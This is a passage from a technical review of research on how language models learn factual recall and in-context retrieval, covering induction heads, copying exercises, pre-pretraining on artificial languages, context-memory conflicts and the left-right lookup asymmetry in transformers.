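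The improvement was limited to similar wording. The copy trained on five forms reached only 16.5% and 22.7% accuracy on two forms that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with those in the first stage. Pretraining had evidently not taught Pythia a fully general way to retrieve new facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B already reached 60.3% on the list form without the varied first stage, probably because its pretraining had taught it more about such requests.

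### The plateau before recall

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how recall developed as small transformers trained on invented biographies. They tested the models on facts about each person, using wordings the models had not seen for that person. The models first learned how common each answer was overall, such as which universities appeared most often. Their loss then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that knew these frequencies but nothing about individuals. The models began to learn which facts belonged to whom only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people.

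The researchers suspected that during the plateau, the models were learning where to attend. To test this, they saved a model's attention patterns at different points in training and trained new models that used them from the start. With patterns from after the plateau, a new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than untrained ones, probably because they directed attention away from the name and toward words that indicate the type of fact.

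The proposed explanation resembles the account of how an induction circuit forms. If the position that predicts the answer barely attends to the name, an error in the answer provides little useful information for adjusting the MLPs that process the name. Once attention improves, the MLPs can learn the facts much faster.

This suggests that a few frequently mentioned people could help the model learn the lookup sooner. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making the $i$th most common person appear with probability

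$$p_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how unevenly people appear in the text. Everyone appears equally often at $\alpha=0$, and the distribution is Zipfian at $\alpha=1$. The plateau was shortest when $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. At 0.7, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth most common. Raising $\alpha$ above this range made the plateau longer again, probably because the model memorised facts about the common people without learning a lookup that worked for others.

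Uneven text also has a drawback after the plateau, because the model learns slowly about people who rarely appear in it. The researchers got better results by training on a small group first and then on everyone equally. In the finished models, fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged recall of the old ones but hardly changed the attention patterns. The models could therefore lose stored facts while keeping much of the mechanism for retrieving them.

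Frequency in the training text affects recall in large models too. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve as model size and the amount of training text on a topic increase. Together, these two factors explained about 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models.

### Learning from the implications of known facts

Retrieving a fact is often only one step towards an answer. A model that learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo" may later have to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) proposes that three groups of components, together called extractive structures, make this possible. Informative components store the new fact, upstream components use the prompt to query it, and downstream components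 turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

According to Feng and colleagues, a model learns these structures when it encounters an implication of a fact it has already stored. The model could memorise the implication separately, or it could predict the implication by retrieving the fact and working out the consequence. Training can then strengthen the components that do this retrieval and inference, and they can later work on new facts.

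If this is right, a model that sees all the implications before the facts should not learn the structures, because it has no facts to retrieve when it learns the implications. To test this, the researchers continued training the base model OLMo-7b on invented relations. For example, "John Doe dax Tokyo" might imply "John Doe wug the tiger", because the tiger is Tokyo's assigned animal. They trained the model on facts and implications about 80 people, then taught it only the facts about 20 new people and tested it on the implications.

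The model learned the original 80 people's facts and implications whichever order it saw them in. It was much better at working out the implications for the new people when it had seen the facts first, or mixed with the implications, than when it had seen the implications first. The mixed condition is closest to ordinary pretraining, in which facts and their consequences are scattered through the text. The model still had some of this ability when the implications came first, so there may be another way to learn it.

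Feng and colleagues also predicted that they could transfer the structures between models by adding a change in weights:

$$W_{\text{graft}}=W_{F'}+(W_{F,I}-W_F)$$

Here $W_F$ is a model trained on the facts, and $W_{F,I}$ is the same model after further training on their implications. The difference between them should contain what the model learned from the implications. The researchers added this difference to $W_{F'}$, a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. If this copy had learned that Paris was John Doe's city, a general lookup should produce the animal for Paris, whereas a memorised implication would still produce the tiger.

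The table shows the average rank of each answer among 20 options. Zero is best, and guessing would give 9.5:

| Model | Animal for the new city | Original animal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the new cities | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| With the graft added | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| With a control graft added | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The control graft came from a model trained on the implications without first learning the facts. It mostly transferred the original answers, while the main graft transferred a way to work out new answers. The main graft also improved the rank of the original animals, so the model had memorised some implications as well.

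The effects also appeared in Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b, but were weaker and depended more on the learning rate and length of training. In some settings, the order of the text made little difference, and the grafts transferred more of the original answers. The results support the proposed mechanism, but they come from continued training on artificial relations, not from changing the original pretraining text.

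Where a model stores a fact also affects how it can use that fact. Feng and colleagues froze the first 24 layers of OLMo-7b and taught it where people lived. The model learned the facts but couldn't use them to work out which languages the people's neighbours spoke. It could when they froze the last eight layers instead. For facts needed in the second step, such as the name of a city's mayor, the last eight layers were the important ones. Their measurements also suggested that late attention heads store some facts, which the three-step account of Geva and colleagues partly anticipated.

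These experiments combine a new fact with one the model knows well. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed to combine two newly learned synthetic facts without writing out the steps, even when training forced the facts into layers in the right order. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes such failures to fine-tuning storing a fact as an answer to output, when the second step needs to read it as an entity. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can recall but not use for inference.

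### When the context contradicts a stored fact

Recall from weights and in-context retrieval have a similar structure. In both, the last position first receives a representation of the request, and later layers use it to select the answer. But recall selects from information that the weights have added rather than from what the text states. The two also seem to rely on partly different heads, since masking retrieval heads barely affected knowledge tests that required an immediate answer.

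Recall from weights competes with copying from context when a prompt contradicts a stored fact. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) tested this with prompts that gave a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. The model could answer "London" from the context or "Warsaw" from its weights. Pythia and GPT-2 models were more likely to give the stored answer if the country appeared often in the training text. This would make sense if pretraining rewards copying most when the model has little stored knowledge to use.

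In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the test on 31 models and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models generally relied more on their weights. Some small models had no stored answer to compete with the context. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not say who wrote the books in the test, even when the context contained no contradiction.

The effect of frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These two models were trained on 36 trillion tokens and may have stored even rare facts securely. Alternatively, the researchers' estimate of how often each country appeared may not match Qwen's training text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found an effect of popularity in all five of its models. In Llama, the share of answers that followed the context fell from 85% for the least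 certain facts to 54% for the most certain.

Small changes to a prompt can matter more than any of the above. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the question changed how often a model gave the stored answer by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the context from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same passage often had the opposite effect. A coherent passage supporting the false statement made every model more likely to follow that statement.

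Context length and the task also matter. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models relied more on stored facts as the context grew longer. *Task Matters* (2025) found that contradictions between the context and stored facts had little effect on tasks that required little stored knowledge but greatly reduced performance on those that required a lot.

Researchers have looked for separate "context heads" and "memory heads" to explain whether a model answers from the context or from its weights. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work by Li and others in which heads switched between these roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changed slightly. A head that promotes the answer from the context in one prompt may therefore promote the stored answer in another.

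## Does training on copying or retrieval tasks build the same circuits?

If induction heads form because lookups help predict ordinary text, training a model directly on copying should produce them too, perhaps sooner. Small models trained only on chained lookups do form induction circuits, but they never have to predict ordinary text. Other researchers have combined copying with ordinary pretraining by mixing in copying exercises, training models on artificial languages first, or building copying into the architecture.

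### Mixing copying exercises into the text

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short exercises to the Pile. For one group of models, each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again, so an induction head could complete the second half. For a second group, the second half was reversed. After "A B C D E", the text continues "E D C B A", so the right token after D is C, which came before D the first time. An anti-induction head finds and copies this token. A third group received both kinds of exercise.

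At the start of training, each text had a 50% chance of having an exercise in front of it. This chance fell steadily to zero over the run:

$$m(t)=0.5\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

The average was therefore 25%. All models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, so the exercises replaced some of the ordinary text.

Sabry and Belz examined the highest-scoring head in each layer to see where copying heads had formed. At 0.13 billion parameters, that head had a positive induction score in 3 layers of the text-only model and 5 layers of the best model trained with exercises. At 0.5 billion, the counts were 7 and 8. At 1 billion, they were 12 for the text-only model and 6 for the one trained with exercises. Sabry and Belz describe the increase in induction activity from the exercises as reliable, but by this count it occurred only in the smaller models.

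The exercises did not consistently improve few-shot learning. On 14 standard tests, the best model trained with exercises scored within 0.3 points of the text-only model at every size. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the text-only model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

All the models trained with exercises were also worse at predicting ordinary text. With forward exercises, perplexity rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest, or about 0.17 and 0.06 nats per token. These models trained on less ordinary text, which may explain part of the increase, as Sabry and Belz acknowledge, and could also have lowered the few-shot scores.

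The reversed exercises did not produce anti-induction heads. Scores stayed near zero, and the highest, about 0.04, came from a model that had seen only forward exercises. Copying backwards probably does little to help a model predict ordinary text. However, the researchers measured the heads only at the end of training, after the exercises had stopped, so anti-induction heads could have formed and then disappeared. The models might also have completed the reversed halves by counting back from the space, which doesn't require matching tokens.

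### A head can be visible without being needed

A high induction score shows that a head behaves like an induction head. The head is needed, or "load-bearing" in Sabry and Belz's term, only if the model does worse without it. If two heads back each other up, both can score high even though the model does no worse when either one alone is removed.

To test which heads were needed, they disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and repeated the 19 simple tasks. The table shows the percentage change in the average score, with the effect of disabling the same number of random heads in parentheses:

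| Training | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| With forward exercises | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With reversed exercises | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

The text-only models lost the most at every size. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises spread copying over more heads, making each one less important.

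This explanation is uncertain. No model had more than 24 heads per layer, so disabling the top 2% meant disabling one head in every layer, even in layers without a real induction head. In the smallest text-only model, only 3 of the 12 disabled heads had a positive induction score. Disabling random heads improved that model's average score by 17%, so the measure is also noisy. At 1 billion parameters, the procedure disabled twice as many heads with positive scores in the text-only model as in the one trained with forward exercises, which alone could explain the larger loss.

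The test also concerns particular heads rather than copying as a whole. A model with many backup heads could rely on copying as much as a model with one important head.

### A head start that fades

Fittschen and colleagues studied what a model keeps from pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on a small and often artificial corpus before ordinary pretraining. They trained models with 127 million parameters on up to 100 million words of English, German or Turkish, on the bracket language Shuffle-Dyck, or on part-of-speech tags. In the tag sequences, "the old dog barked" becomes "determiner, adjective, noun, verb".

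They then trained each model on new English text with a new tokenizer, after resetting the embeddings and the output layer. Any benefit from the first stage had to come from the layers in between. The table shows how much lower perplexity was than in a model that had skipped the first stage, using the best amount of first-stage training for each corpus:

| First stage | Reduction after 10 million words of English |
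|---|---|
| English | 45% |
| Turkish | 37% |
| German | 35% |
| Part-of-speech tags | 20% |
| Shuffle-Dyck | 11% |

Starting with Turkish or German gave most of the benefit that starting with English did, so most of the benefit didn't come from knowledge of English. The benefit had also faded after 300 million words, when models that had started with 100 million words of English were only about 1% better than those with no first stage, while those that had started with Shuffle-Dyck were 3% better.

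The pre-pretrained model's advantage on English was largest while only that model had induction heads, and mostly disappeared as the other model formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words. For this batch size and context size, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads form at about 39 million tokens, or 27 million words. The model without a first stage therefore formed them at roughly the normal time, and pre-pretraining caused the other model to have them earlier.

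The second stage reused the circuit from the first. When Fittschen and colleagues trained the same pre-pretrained model three times with different second-stage seeds, most induction heads appeared in the same places each time. The average overlap between runs was 0.83 after English and 0.87 after tags, where 1 means identical sets. Three runs from the same random starting weights had no induction heads in common.

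### Transplanting the circuit

To test whether the circuit caused the advantage, the researchers copied parts of the model pre-pretrained on English into a randomly initialised one. They also did the reverse, giving those parts new random weights in the pre-pretrained model and leaving the rest unchanged. They then trained each model on 30 million words and measured how much of the original advantage it had:

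| Parts | Advantage when transplanted | Advantage left when randomised |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% | 6% |
| The same six heads without the first layer | 15% | 59% |

Transplanting the full circuit recovered 79% of the advantage, about twice as much as transplanting random heads. The parts also worked much better together than separately, as expected if the later heads depend on the first layer.

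The randomisation results are harder to interpret. Randomising the first layer alone removed 70% of the advantage, while randomising only the six heads removed 41%. The transplant included the whole first layer, which may do things unrelated to copying, and the transplanted weights could contain traces of English.

Fittschen and colleagues used their hand-built circuit, which contains no weights from the trained model, to test whether the ability to copy was enough to provide the benefit of pre-pretraining. After 30 million words, the model with this circuit had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the pre-pretrained model and 88.4 for the model without pre-pretraining. The circuit therefore recovered 102% of the advantage, which is strong evidence that the ability to copy was enough, though they tested this only at 30 million words.

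The hand-built circuit also shows how a previous-token head can ignore the tokens and attend only by distance. The head forms its queries and keys from the fixed signal that the first layer's MLP supplies, so they differ between positions only because RoPE rotates them. The attention score at distance $\Delta$ is then

$$\ell(\Delta)=\sum_p A_p\cos(\theta_p\Delta-\varphi_p)$$

Here $p$ is a pair of dimensions, $\theta_p$ is how far it rotates per position, $A_p$ is its strength and $\varphi_p$ is an adjustable angle. For the fast pairs, the researchers set $\varphi_p=\theta_p$, so each term becomes $A_p\cos(\theta_p(\Delta-1))$, which is highest one position back.

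The slow pairs barely change over short distances, so they can lower the score by a nearly constant amount. The researchers chose this amount to cancel the fast pairs' score two positions back. The total is then positive at a distance of one, about zero at two and negative beyond that. The induction heads instead use the slow pairs to match tokens, because matching should depend on content rather than distance.

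### Repetition without meaning

The model trained on part-of-speech tags formed an induction circuit even though the tags contain no names, facts or other words, so the circuit can form without word meaning.

In the terms Aoyama and colleagues use, repetition in Shuffle-Dyck, which produced no induction heads, is frequent but unreliable. Each of its 128 kinds of token appears about 16 times in a sequence of 2,048. But the program that generates the sequences chooses each bracket at random, subject to which types are open, so what followed a bracket last time is a poor guide to what will follow it now.

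In the tag sequences, grammar makes the next tag depend on the current one, and a writer may reuse the same constructions. This probably makes copying useful, but the experiment did not vary how reliably the tags repeat. The comparison suggests that a text needs repetition that helps predict what comes next, and that neither word meaning nor long-distance dependencies can replace it.

### Training on artificial languages first

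A language made entirely of copying might seem the best preparation for retrieval. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tested one alongside three bracket languages. Its sequences repeat a string exactly, as in "123123". They pre-pretrained models with 160 million parameters on each language and then trained them on 665 million tokens of English. The second column below gives the loss on English and the third the loss on passages that contain a repeated list of nouns:

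| First stage | English | Repeated lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 3.393 |
| English | 3.754 | 3.354 |
| Copying | 3.792 | 3.341 |
| Shuffle-Dyck | 3.741 | 3.297 |

Training on copying first slightly improved performance on the repeated lists but did not help with English overall. The small increase in loss on English is within the variation between runs. One likely reason for the lack of benefit is that models without the first stage had also learned to copy by then. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that, in this set-up, such a model forms induction heads at about 92 million tokens, long before the experiment ended.

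Another possible reason is that the MLPs interfered with retrieval in the "123123" experiment, which transferred the whole model. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models on simple artificial tasks and then on finding one of 30 values from its key. After training on copying, transferring only the attention layers gave accuracy 80 percentage points higher than transferring the whole model. The attention layers had learned something useful for retrieval, but transferring the MLPs with them lowered accuracy.

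Shuffle-Dyck helped most with repeated lists, even though it produced no induction heads in Fittschen and colleagues' experiment, so it must have helped in some other way. Hu and colleagues identified the roughly half of attention heads that mattered most for predicting the brackets. After training on English, the model did better with only these heads than with only a random set of the same size. Training on brackets had evidently left the model with heads that were useful for English, though the experiment doesn't show what they did.

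Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, suggest that such languages work best when the right earlier token is easy to find. A closing bracket in Shuffle-Dyck may have several possible partners, so they designed a language with markers that identify the right one. Their language reduced the training needed to reach a given loss by 31%, compared with 29% for Shuffle-Dyck. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it only weakly supports the idea.

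### Do the benefits hold up?

In Hu and colleagues' largest experiment, Shuffle-Dyck let a 1-billion-parameter model reach the same loss with 33% fewer tokens. Later attempts to reproduce such benefits had mixed results.

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, trained models on bracket languages before training them on one of six natural languages. For their smallest models, they ran each of 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokenizer three times. This pre-pretraining helped in all three runs for 20 combinations, hurt in all three for 6, and gave mixed results for the other 22. English was the most consistent, with a benefit in every run for 7 of its 8 combinations.

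The benefit can also depend on the random weights a model starts with. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4% perplexity improvement from pre-pretraining on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. When they reduced the scale of the initial embeddings, the model without pre-pretraining improved by 9.0%, and the difference between the two models disappeared.

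They also created DeclRef, an artificial corpus designed to teach retrieval, which assigns values to names and later refers to a name so that the model has to find its value. With total computation held fixed, models trained first on DeclRef or any other corpus they tried predicted English no better than models trained only on English. When they instead kept the amount of English fixed and added pre-pretraining on brackets or cellular automata, the added training helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of English. With the best starting weights, this benefit had disappeared by 1 billion tokens.

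One reason may be that the models forget. Stern and colleagues found that models got worse at predicting the first-stage material as soon as training on English began. Making that material 5% of every training batch prevented the forgetting but did not reliably improve predictions of English. As with the copying exercises, a model could keep a skill without benefiting from it elsewhere.

Results at larger scale are more favourable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. Shuffle-Dyck raised the average score on ten tests by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training text. Only artificial tasks that improved the recall of repeated lists led to better test scores.

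This doesn't directly contradict Stern and colleagues, who mainly measured loss on English and gave both kinds of model the same total computation. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most combinations only once and did not vary the starting weights. Their results support a link between retrieval and general performance, but they don't show that induction heads are responsible, especially since Shuffle-Dyck did not produce induction heads in the smaller experiment.

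### Building copying into the architecture

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave transformers a separate component for copying. The model produces an ordinary prediction $p_{\text{LM}}$ and also assigns a weight $\alpha_t(\tau)$ to each position $\tau$ in the text so far. It combines them as

$$p(v)=(1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v)+\lambda_t\sum_{\tau\le t:\,x_\tau=v}\alpha_t(\tau)$$

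The sum covers every position that contains the token $v$, and $\lambda_t$ is the weight on copying. Suppose the ordinary prediction gives "Patel" a probability of 0.01, and two earlier mentions of the name receive weights of 0.6 and 0.3. If $\lambda_t$ is 0.5, the combined probability is $0.5\times0.01+0.5\times0.9=0.455$.

At 1.7 billion parameters, models with this copying component formed 4 induction heads, while ordinary models formed 13 to 15. They also copied better. On a 2,048-token sequence whose second half repeated the first, an ordinary model with full attention had an average loss of 13.8 on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 that uniform guessing would give. The model with the copying component predicted that half almost perfectly.

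This supports the idea that induction heads form in response to a need for copying. In the HAPAX experiment, training stopped rewarding copying, and models formed few strong induction heads. Here, training still rewarded copying, but another component could do it, and again fewer heads formed. The number of induction heads therefore seems to depend on how much copying is left for the attention layers to do.

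However, the new component probably replaces only part of the circuit. It mainly does what the induction head would otherwise do. Because it only compares the states at different positions, an earlier layer still has to mark each position with the token before it, usually through a previous-token head.

The copying component also changes how the rest of the model learns. In an ordinary model, the output layer removes more than 99% of the training signal's magnitude, and the component gives the signal a less restricted route. When Godey and Artzi blocked this route, most of the improvement disappeared. Models with the component also got better at predicting tokens they did not copy. Some of the reduction in induction heads could therefore come from this change in training rather than from having another way to copy.

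The component learned when and what to copy from next-token prediction on web text, without labels for either. This was enough for retrieval over long distances. In a version of the model where every attention layer could attend to only the last 256 tokens, adding the component raised average accuracy from 14.3% to 99.4% on needle-in-a-haystack tests of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. With full attention, accuracy rose only from 49.7% to 54.8%. Ordinary text can therefore train a dedicated retrieval component as well as induction heads, but how well the component works depends on the rest of the architecture.

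## What does fine-tuning for retrieval change in a pretrained model?

Fine-tuning starts with the circuits that pretraining produced, whereas copying exercises mixed into pretraining shape the weights alongside ordinary text. If brief fine-tuning makes a model good at a retrieval task, it may have built a new circuit, strengthened a weak one, or only made the model use a circuit it already had.

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate these possibilities. It compares how well models find the token after an earlier token with how well they find the token before it, a lookup that ordinary text rarely requires.

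### The token on the right or the one on the left

Each test gives the model a string of characters followed by a query character. The model has to return the character next to the query's earlier occurrence. If the query occurs several times, the task specifies the first or the last occurrence:

| String | Query | Occurrence | Answer on the right | Answer on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n s 0 w 6 u p 9 v 8 | u | Only one | p | 6 |
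| c 8 r 5 r 5 r 3 r 6 r 0 | r | First | 5 | 8 |
| c 8 r 5 r 5 r 3 r 6 r 0 | r | Last | 0 | 6 |

In other tests, the model has to copy a whole string forwards or backwards, which amounts to a right or left lookup for each character.

An induction head can find the answer on the right, and an anti-induction head can find the one on the left. Both can rely on the same previous-token head, which marks u in the first string as "preceded by 6". An induction head attends to tokens based on such marks, whereas the anti-induction head attends to the earlier u and copies its mark, 6.

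Veitsman and colleagues used C-RASP[pos], a small programming language based on counting the earlier positions that meet a condition, to predict which tasks a transformer can learn in a general form. Huang and colleagues had proved, under an idealised model of training, that a transformer that learns a task solvable by a C-RASP[pos] program will also succeed on inputs longer than those it trained on. In experiments, transformers have failed on longer inputs when the task has no such program, but no one has proved that they must.

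When the query $q$ occurs once, the program only has to record which pairs of neighbours the string contains. If $\mathrm{pair}_{ab}$ is true when $a$ comes immediately before $b$, the answer is the character $a$ for which

$$\mathrm{pair}_{qa}\ \text{is true (right)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathrm{pair}_{aq}\ \text{is true (left)}$$

The two programs differ only in the order of the letters. Veitsman and colleagues proved that the same symmetry holds for all their tasks, so if a program exists for one direction, one also exists for the other.

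It matters more whether the task specifies the first or the last occurrence of a character. A program in this language can pick out the first occurrence by checking, at each position, whether the same character appeared earlier. No program in the language can pick out the last occurrence, because attention only reaches backwards and can't detect whether the character appears again later. No program in the language can copy strings with repeated characters either.

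A program's existence doesn't guarantee that transformers will learn both directions equally easily. But when the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on strings of up to 50 characters, the models handled both directions of the single-occurrence and first-occurrence tasks and stayed accurate on strings of up to 150 characters.

### Pretrained models favour the right

The researchers then prompted base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion). Each prompt included several worked examples, and the strings were 10 to 50 characters long. The left and right versions of a task used the same strings.

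Every model retrieved more accurately to the right than to the left, and copied better forwards than backwards, at every length and with every prompt. The gap remained when the prompt contained only examples, so the words "left" and "right" can't have caused it. Larger and instruction-tuned models did better on the left, but the gap was still clear.

The table compares the theory with these results and with a later fine-tuning experiment on GPT-2 XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters:

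| Task | Should work on longer inputs? | Prompted Llama and Qwen models | Fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of a single occurrence | Yes | Fairly good on the right, worse on the left | Perfect in both directions |
| Neighbour of the first occurrence | Yes | Poor, and worse on the left | Perfect in both directions |
| Neighbour of the last occurrence | No | Poor, and worse on the left | Accuracy drops |
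| Copying without repeated characters | Yes | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect in both directions |
| Copying with repeated characters | No | Nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | Accuracy drops |

The prompted models' strengths fit the demands of ordinary text much better than they fit what the architecture can learn most generally. The models copied repeated characters forwards almost perfectly, although the theory predicts trouble on longer inputs, and they did badly on the first-occurrence task, which a small transformer can learn in full. Ordinary text often repeats phrases, but it rarely requires a model to find what came before a word or what followed its first use.

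The direction of prediction also matters. Next-token models always predict what comes after the current token. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so the token after a gap can also help identify what belongs in it. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that small masked diffusion models develop circuits for matching on either side. Their first layer contains previous-token heads as well as next-token heads, which attend from the hidden token to the one on its right. The bias toward the right therefore probably comes from predicting text from left to right, and not from the text alone.

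The gap also appears in practical tasks. Veitsman and colleagues gave models a list of changes to a software project, newest first. Llama models reproduced the list almost perfectly in the same order but did worse when reversing it. Qwen2.5 models scored 10% or less on the task, even with only five changes in the list.

### Fine-tuning removes the gap but not the limit

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 XL on each task, using strings of up to 100 characters, and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. They counted only runs whose training loss reached zero. The left-right gap largely disappeared, and accuracy on the longer strings matched the theory in every task.

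On the last-occurrence tasks and on copying with repeated characters, GPT-2 XL learned the training examples but not a method that worked on longer strings. Fine-tuning gave it a skill that pretraining had left undeveloped, but neither kind of training overcame the architecture's limit. This is the study's clearest separation of the effects of training text from the limits of the architecture. It comes from one fairly small model, though, and the researchers note that the limit may matter less for models trained on much longer inputs.

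Larger pretrained models make errors of the kind the theory predicts. Llama and Qwen models copied passages of about 500 tokens from recent research papers without a mistake. When they copied scrambled Latin filler text of the same length, nearly all their errors began at a token that was followed by different tokens in different places. For example, one passage ended with "magnam", but the model continued with "velit", which had followed "magnam" earlier, and inserted several extra words. Such tokens make up a large share of repetitive text, so some errors would begin at them by chance. The test shows that ambiguity causes copying errors, but it doesn't directly test the prediction about length, because the passages were much shorter than the texts these models had trained on.

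Veitsman and colleagues measured attention during copying to see how fine-tuning had removed the gap. Training on forward copying strengthened attention to the next character in the original string, as in an induction head. Training on backward copying strengthened attention to the same character, as in an anti-induction head.

They also blocked each mechanism in all heads at once. They first ran the model without the marks that previous-token heads leave, then inserted the resulting unmarked keys into a normal run to disable induction, or the unmarked values to disable anti-induction. In the fine-tuned models, blocking anti-induction reduced backward copying to zero and left forward copying intact. Blocking induction did the opposite. The pretrained models showed the same pattern, but less completely.

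The anti-induction mechanism was therefore already contributing before fine-tuning. Sabry and Belz found almost no sign of the mechanism after mixing reversed strings into pretraining, but they never trained their models on the task alone.

It is less certain that fine-tuning strengthened the same individual heads. Blocking a mechanism everywhere doesn't identify which heads perform it, and the researchers suggest that useful heads may move to higher layers during fine-tuning. The attention measure could also include duplicate-token heads, which have the same attention pattern. If pretraining had already produced these and the previous-token heads, fine-tuning might only have had to make the duplicate-token heads copy the marks.

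### Harder kinds of backward lookup

Training on backward lookup doesn't always work this well. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) trained a model to perform several table lookups in a row. The model learned almost perfectly when each step meant finding an entry on the left of a line and reading the one on the right, but learning stalled when the direction was reversed. Writing out the reversed pairs in the table restored nearly perfect performance, so the number of steps wasn't the obstacle.

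Newer models also have trouble counting back from the end of a list. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *The Position Curse* that Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter of a four-letter list 27% of the time. Given a position counted from the start of a 20-item list, Qwen3.5-9B found the right item 83.9% of the time. When the position was counted from the end, it did so only 16.1% of the time, although it could count the items in a list perfectly.

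Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on retrieval questions using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The model's accuracy at indexing backwards in short Python lists rose from 17% to 71%. Its accuracy at indexing forwards rose from 93% to 99%, so it was still less accurate backwards.

The gap may have a different cause from the one in *Born a Transformer*. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models label each item with its position, counted from the start, as they process the input. Finding the third item from the end would then require subtraction, whereas an anti-induction head only has to match a token and copy its neighbour.

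### Fine-tuning on arithmetic improves a lookup

Fine-tuning can improve retrieval even when the training isn't about retrieval. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested the base model Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it by describing the contents of seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in box F", and asking what one box contained. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations. Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat by updating all the weights.

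The researchers identified 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do the task alone. They then disabled all the other heads in each model, replacing their outputs with averages:

| Model | Accuracy with all heads | Accuracy with Llama's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero, so the original circuit survived fine-tuning. Most of the circuit's heads did the same jobs in all four models. Some found the object's position in the description, others passed that position on, and a third group attended to the object and copied its name.

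The 72 heads retain 88% to 89% of the accuracy of the arithmetic models, Goat and FLoat, which Prakash and colleagues take as evidence that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism. But these heads account for only 7 of the 16 percentage points of improvement over Llama-7B in Goat, and only 6 in FLoat. A new search found a circuit of 175 heads in each model, including most of the original ones. The additional heads did the same kinds of work, so the fine-tuned models use the same method with more than twice as many heads.

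The researchers also copied the outputs of particular heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B as it read the same text. Copying the outputs of the final group raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, so the base model can use the improved signal without further training. The improvement may not have come from the final group itself, though, because its output also depends on the earlier heads. Copying only the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably, so at least part of the improvement occurred at or before that stage.

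### Real and artificial training data favour many of the same heads

If pretraining determines which heads are good at retrieval, fine-tuning on very different data should favour many of the same heads. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) tested this in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* while extending the context windows of two instruction-tuned models from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. They trained only the attention heads, using either real examples of a task or artificial ones. Some artificial examples replaced names with four-character codes or filled the text with repeated sentences such as "The grass is green". Others contained only code-like dictionaries.

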